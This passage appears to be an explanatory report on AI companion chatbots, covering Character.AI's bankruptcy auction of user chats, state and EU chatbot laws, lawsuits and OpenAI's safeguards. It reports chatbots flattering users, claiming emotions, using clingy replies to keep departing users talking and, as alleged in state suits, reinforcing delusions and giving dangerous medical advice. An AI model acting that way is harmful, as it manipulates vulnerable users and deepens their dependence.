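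Character.AI's records showed that more than 21.6 million American accounts had been created by March 2025, more than 2.1 million of them by people who gave an age under 18. The company holds the text of conversations and audio calls, payment details and device information. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, adds that users had told its "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The proposed sale also included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

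Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia sent the court a notice of nine conditions for any buyer, as Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, reported. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) sets them out:

- age checks that do not rely only on the birth date a user gives
- limits on open-ended chats with minors
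- removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers
- safeguards for users in crisis
- a privacy programme
- a way to opt out of advertising that works across all of a user's devices
- no training of AI models on chats beyond what users, or their parents, had validly agreed to
- a chance for all users to delete their data before any sale
- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human

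The notice warned of possible objections but was not binding. Judge Brendan Shannon approved the auction rules on 4 November, after indicating that he would overrule the states' objections to them. The next day the company filed a standard contract for buyers of everything Disney did not want. The contract contained none of the nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

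On 14 November, Character.AI chose a first bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company registered in Delaware the day before. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to assume certain liabilities. Character.AI's statements in the signed contract about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators would lapse when the sale closed. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent.

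Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, so users could not find out who would own their conversations. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge approved the bidder only on condition that the company name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

By then the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, who filed a formal challenge on 23 November. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the proposed terms would not bind the buyer to Character.AI's privacy policy and would let it resell people's data and ignore their requests to erase it.

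Much of the legal dispute is about what Character.AI had promised, because bankruptcy law gives customers extra protection, including a possible privacy ombudsman, when a company has promised not to transfer their data. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's privacy policy stated, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." But the policy also allowed the company to pass users' information to a firm that was buying its business, according to ConductAtlas. Bot Mutiny argues that Character.AI never promised not to transfer the data. The attorneys general say that state law forbids the sale in any case. A lawyer may be able to reconcile the two clauses, but a user who read the first and then confided in a "therapist" chatbot would probably not have expected their information to be auctioned.

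Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. The next day, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) put the winning bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash part at $24.7 million. The cash comes to about $1.30 for each American account not registered to a minor, and it also pays for the brand, the apps and the AI models. Disney won its licence for $20 million.

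Character.AI denied it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running and that users' information would move with it so they could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This would benefit users who are attached to their companions. If the court kept all the chats out of the sale, it would protect people's secrets but might take away their companions, and the episodes at Replika and OpenAI show how much that can hurt.

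Asking each user would avoid forcing the same choice on everyone, and many would probably respond. About 1.9 million customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe deleted their accounts within months of its 2025 bankruptcy, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri.

The company also said that it would not transfer under-18 users' accounts or data to the buyer. This met part of the states' demands, but Character.AI can exclude only the users it knows are minors. The states say it did not check ages adequately between 2022 and 2025 and probably recorded many children as adults. The promise may also not cover users who have since turned 18, such as someone who was 16 in 2023, whereas the states wanted to protect any chat that a user wrote as a minor.

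The sale was not yet final in early December. The court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both deals around the end of the month. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a venture fund run by Octave owns all of Smirks and Pangs. If that deal falls through, the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform instead. Users had not chosen either bidder when they started confiding in the platform's characters.

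## Laws and design rules meant to protect reliant users

A legislature can make a chatbot identify itself, restrict what its deployer does with users' trust, reserve therapy for licensed people, or control how chatbots talk to children. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, writes that Congress has done little to regulate AI, so most American rules come from the states. In early December 2026 the main laws stood as follows:

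| Law | Status | Who can enforce it, and the main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | In force since February 2025 | National authorities; up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Utah, mental health chatbots | In force since May 2025 | The state; up to $2,500 per violation |
| Illinois, AI therapy | In force since August 2025 | The state; up to $10,000 per violation |
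| New York, companion notices | In force since November 2025 | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Injured users; their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York, unsafe features for minors | Starts 1 January 2027 | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |
| California, Adam's Law | Starts 1 January 2027, but most duties start 1 July | Public prosecutors, up to $15,000 per affected child; harmed children and their parents can also sue |

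### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as any AI system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations. It exempts customer service bots and some video game characters and voice assistants. In *Adam's Law* (2026), the lawyers Eichen and Leong conclude that this definition probably also covers some general-purpose assistants.

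The company only has to tell adults that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, so an app that presents its characters as AI may never have to show adults a notice. The company must always tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI, and must remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

New York's rule, set out in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), covers adults too. Users of an AI companion must see or hear a notice that they are not communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of their first interaction each day and at least every three hours if an interaction continues.

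If the bus driver chats for forty minutes every night, he will get one notice a night in New York and perhaps none in California. He will never see a three-hour reminder in either state, because those reach only people in very long conversations. Such people may be the ones most in need of a break, but the reminders don't address a nightly habit of short chats.

The interviews with Replika users gave little sign that they forgot they were talking to a machine, though preventing this is the obvious reason for such notices. Woebot's users gave it high bond scores despite reminders. Many Character.AI users call their character a friend or partner, even though its chats have long carried a warning that what the characters say is made up.

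Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, gives a subtler reason for the notices in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He accepts that people know the chatbot is an AI but says they begin to treat it as human, and he argues that a reminder "interrupts that process". But people respond socially to computers even when they are fully aware that they are using one, so there is reason to doubt that another reminder would stop them. It might still create a pause that leads some users to end the conversation.

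Users of Kirk and colleagues' warmer chatbots became more inclined to think that AI is conscious. The notice may not change that belief, because a user can hold it while knowing that the chatbot is not human. The notice could also be cruel at the wrong moment. A widower who has just described his wife's funeral may not be helped by a message that nobody human is listening.

These arguments rely on evidence from related areas, and only an experiment on the notices themselves could settle the question. Researchers would randomly assign regular users to see the New York notice, a suggestion to take a break, or nothing, then compare their time on the app, separation distress and contact with other people after a few months. California's reporting rules won't settle it, because from July 2027 companies must report how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures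 for responding to suicidal thoughts, but not whether users took breaks.

California and New York also require a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. This duty depends much less on what users believe about the machine. But a count of referrals doesn't measure how many people called the crisis service, and a chatbot could give someone a hotline number and then continue a conversation that makes things worse.

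### Limits on what companies do with users' trust

Utah's law goes furthest in restricting how companies make money from what users confide. It applies to generative AI chatbots that the company presents as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or that a reasonable person would believe can do so. With some exceptions, the company may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or what they type. Advertisements in the conversation must be labeled and disclose the sponsor. The company may not use what someone has typed to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it.

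That last rule matters more than the label, because "Sponsored" labels barely changed what people chose in the book experiment. If the driver told a therapy app in Utah that he drinks to fall asleep, the company could not use the remark to sell him a sleep aid. Read literally, the rule also forbids using such remarks to withhold an unsuitable advertisement, though a company could avoid that problem by showing no advertisements.

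The law's main weakness is its scope. The driver confides in ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general-purpose assistant, so the law probably doesn't protect the same remark about drinking there. Most people who seek emotional support from AI also use general-purpose assistants for it.

The EU AI Act has a broader ban that covers every kind of chatbot. It prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

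A regulator would have to prove each part. When a companion tells a departing user it has "one more thing" to say, the technique is arguably manipulative, but it kept people talking for only an extra 82 seconds, which is hardly significant harm. A regulator would have a better case if the same line had kept a particular user awake every night for months. Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, though a lawyer might argue that severe isolation counts as a social situation.

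In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that would bar companies from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Companies would have to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. They would also need separate consent before training models on users' conversations.

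Of these rules, letting users leave easily has the best experimental support, because chatbot messages that discourage leaving prolong conversations. Requiring companies to monitor users for dependence is harder to justify. They would have to analyse users' emotional states, which advertisers would also want to know, and their classifiers would raise many false alarms if dependence is rare.

### Who may offer therapy

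Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. Companies may not offer or advertise AI therapy to the public. Therapists may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

The strongest argument for this law is that chatbots should not deceive users. Someone who believes a chatbot is a licensed psychiatrist may follow dangerous advice or put off seeing a real one, and Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI is based on that kind of deception. The law also steers people towards therapists who have a duty of confidentiality.

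But the law may keep out the better-tested products. Therabot's developers could not simply sell it as therapy in Illinois, despite the results of its trial. ChatGPT is not sold as therapy, so people there can still use it for the same purpose. A company can also describe a chatbot as a "wellness" product without changing its instructions.

California's new law for children, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat a child's health problems, unless the chatbot is designed to do so and federal regulators oversee it as a medical device. In principle, this exception rewards companies that produce evidence for their chatbots, but Woebot's closure suggests that few will be able to afford the regulatory process.

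### How chatbots may talk to children

SB 1119, better known as Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents blame ChatGPT. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it.

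From July 2027, a company that lets under-18s use a companion chatbot must start them on restrictive settings that only a parent can change. The chatbot may not send push notifications or carry memories from one conversation to the next, with a partial exception for those aged 16 and 17. A child can chat for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day. The daily limit covers all of one company's companion chatbots, but a teenager who reaches it can switch to another company's.

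The law also requires reasonable measures against a list of behaviours. Several of these match tactics and effects that researchers have studied. All of the studies below involved adults.

| Adam's Law restricts | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child should return often | Clingy replies to a goodbye made people stay longer |
| Claiming to be conscious or to have emotions | Warmer chatbots, which simulated emotion, strengthened belief in AI consciousness |
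| Excessive praise | Three weeks of flattery left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives |
| Asking for money to keep the relationship going | One woman paid for messages to win back an AI boyfriend; no experiment |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Memory had little effect on liking or mental health over a month |
| Long sessions | Heavy users fared worse, but they chose how much to use the chatbot |

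Rules about what a chatbot says have better support than limits on memory and time, although the limits are easier to enforce. For example, a parent can check whether a session ended after an hour more easily than whether praise was "disproportionate to the context," which is a matter of opinion.

The law also restricts "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". The wording allows a chatbot to comfort an upset child, but presumably not to add that she can always come to it instead of her friends. A company would have to decide which replies between those two are allowed, and a cautious company may train its chatbot to change the subject.

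Advertising rules for children resemble Utah's but apply to a wider range of chatbots. A company may not sell a child's personal information or use personal information from a chat to target advertisements. It may show a labelled advertisement based on an interest in goods or services that the child expresses during the session. For example, the company could show an advertisement for running shoes to a 15-year-old who asks about them, but it could not choose the advertisement based on her remark that she runs to stop thinking about her parents' divorce.

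New York's law for minors, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, sets stricter limits on what chatbots may say and covers more products. *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) applies to almost any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, and lists twelve "unsafe" features. A chatbot may not offer minors personal opinions, flatter them, ask them unprompted questions about feelings, or present itself as having emotions or a personal relationship with them.

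One rule in the bill would bar a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal life that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The chatbot could not ask on Tuesday how Monday's interview went, a question that makes users feel remembered. But if a girl mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday night, the chatbot also could not take them into account on Tuesday, because the bill has no exception for safety. California's law has one, since it does not count information needed to keep a child safe as memory.

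Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. She said it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a boy writes that he failed an exam, the reply "How are you feeling about it?" could count as a direct response or a forbidden emotional question. The attorney general can issue regulations to clarify this.

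California may have left a gap in its protections for children. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, with no delayed start date, but the duties that replace them begin six months later. As written, the law gives Californian children no statutory right to either set of protections between January and July 2027, except those that also cover adults, such as the crisis procedure.

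Adam's Law also requires independent audits, with the first due by 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, and these probably include most companies that sell only companion chatbots.

### Checking users' ages

Rules for minors work only if companies can tell which users are minors. California lets companies either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. New York's law has much the same effect, since companies may offer the restricted features only after using an approved method to establish that a user is an adult.

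Eichen and Leong explain how age checks will work in California. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system records their age and passes apps an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. People who use a chatbot through a web browser may need another check. Proposed state regulations would require more than ticking a box, and would allow government identification, age estimates from a photograph of the face, or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else.

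Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s before these laws required it to. In October 2025, it announced that the change would take effect by 25 November, starting with a two-hour daily limit that would shrink over the following weeks. It planned to identify minors using its own age model and an outside verification company. The gradual limit gave teenagers some time to adjust, which matters because abruptly losing a companion has caused distress. The restrictions did nothing for children whom the company had recorded as adults, and the states seeking to attach conditions to the company's sale say there were probably many.

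### Regulators and lawsuits

Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) links the first state laws to growing public scrutiny, which also prompted an investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, limit minors' use of them and make money from engagement. The orders sought information and did not accuse any company of breaking the law, but the answers could reveal whether any of them keeps clingy replies on purpose.

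In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data. It also found that Luka had no way of checking users' ages when the authority issued an order against it in February 2023, and that the checks Luka added later were still inadequate. The case was about data protection, so it did not decide whether Replika makes people dependent.

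Megan Garcia filed the first prominent lawsuit over a death after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. He had formed a close relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

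Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company has denied responsibility. Dozens more private suits have followed. In one, described in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents families, announced three more on 16 October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

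Governments have begun to sue as well. In June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI, and British Columbia followed in September. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states coordinated these suits and that long passages in them are identical.

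According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to build trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Iowa's attorney general said the chatbot posed as a "fake friend". OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

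These remain allegations, and the October suits are at an early stage. Research can give the courts only limited help. A randomised trial can show that a warmer chatbot increases attachment on average, but a court has to decide what happened to one person, who may have been ill or in distress before the first conversation. Chat records can't show what that person would have done if the chatbot had replied differently.

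### What companies have done themselves

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. During long sessions, users see a message suggesting a break, which they can dismiss. OpenAI announced the feature without results showing that it shortened sessions or reduced reliance. The company could easily test this by withholding the reminder from a random group of users.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that more than 170 clinicians had helped it train ChatGPT to reply better in sensitive conversations. For emotional reliance, it estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut replies that broke the company's rules by 80% in everyday use. In a set of difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. GPT-5 also scored better in automated tests.

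OpenAI produced the 80% estimate. The 42% figure came from clinicians OpenAI had recruited, so it is the closest to an outside check, and it shows a smaller improvement. The two figures don't contradict each other because they cover different conversations and comparisons. Clinicians who rated the same reply agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often disagree about what a good reply is. You also can't tell from an 80% fall how many bad replies remain unless you know the starting rate.

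OpenAI publishes the principles it trains its models to follow in a document called the Model Spec. A section added in October 2025, on respecting real-world ties, discourages replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even when a user sees the chatbot as a companion. If a user writes that the chatbot is the only one who understands him, the model should respond kindly and support his ties to other people.

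Outsiders can test a chatbot against published principles, which they can't do with a secret system prompt. But the principles don't bind OpenAI, which can rewrite them at any time. They also cover only OpenAI's own models, so developers who build companion apps on other models can make their chatbots as needy as they like.

### Objections

Some people see these rules as paternalistic. They argue that an adult who enjoys an evening with Replika harms nobody, and that the state doesn't require reminders for people who watch television for three hours. The objection has some force against reminders, which treat every user as confused. It is much weaker against a rule that bars chatbots from pressuring users to stay, because that rule helps users leave when they have already decided to.

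American laws place few limits on adults' conversations with chatbots. A chatbot may flatter adult users, claim to love them and remember everything they have told it. Lawmakers have restricted these designs only for children, although almost no experiments have tested how the designs affect children.

A second objection is that the rules will take support away from isolated people. Many of the young people who asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody else, and a girl who is afraid of her parents can't ask them to change her settings. When a child threatens self-harm, Adam's Law as enacted lets the company either alert a parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line, and the company need not notify a parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. News accounts, including Lecher's, describe the law simply as requiring companies to alert parents.

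In the trials, people who used a cold chatbot for a month were no worse off in mental or social health than people who used a warm one, so making a chatbot less affectionate may do little harm to new users, though it could harm existing users more. In Do and colleagues' study of 19 changes to chatbots, posts expressed more loneliness when a company offered no practical help with a loss. Laws that remove memory or romance from a product could require companies to provide such help, for instance by giving users notice and a copy of their conversations. Neither of the new state laws for minors requires this.

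The privacy objection concerns adults as much as children, because a company can't identify minors without checking everyone. Suppose a million people use a chatbot and 50,000 of them are under 18. If a program that estimates age from faces mistakes 5% of the adults for minors, 47,500 adults will have to prove their age, nearly as many as the minors the law is meant to protect. Some will do so by giving identification to a company that also holds their private conversations.

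California and New York have both tried to limit the personal information that age checks expose. California's age signal gives an app only the user's age bracket. New York requires at least two methods of checking age, one of which must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. The company must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires it to keep it. A person who has told a chatbot about his drinking may reasonably want more than a promise of deletion. Cryptographic methods would serve him best because the company never receives a document it could leak or sell.
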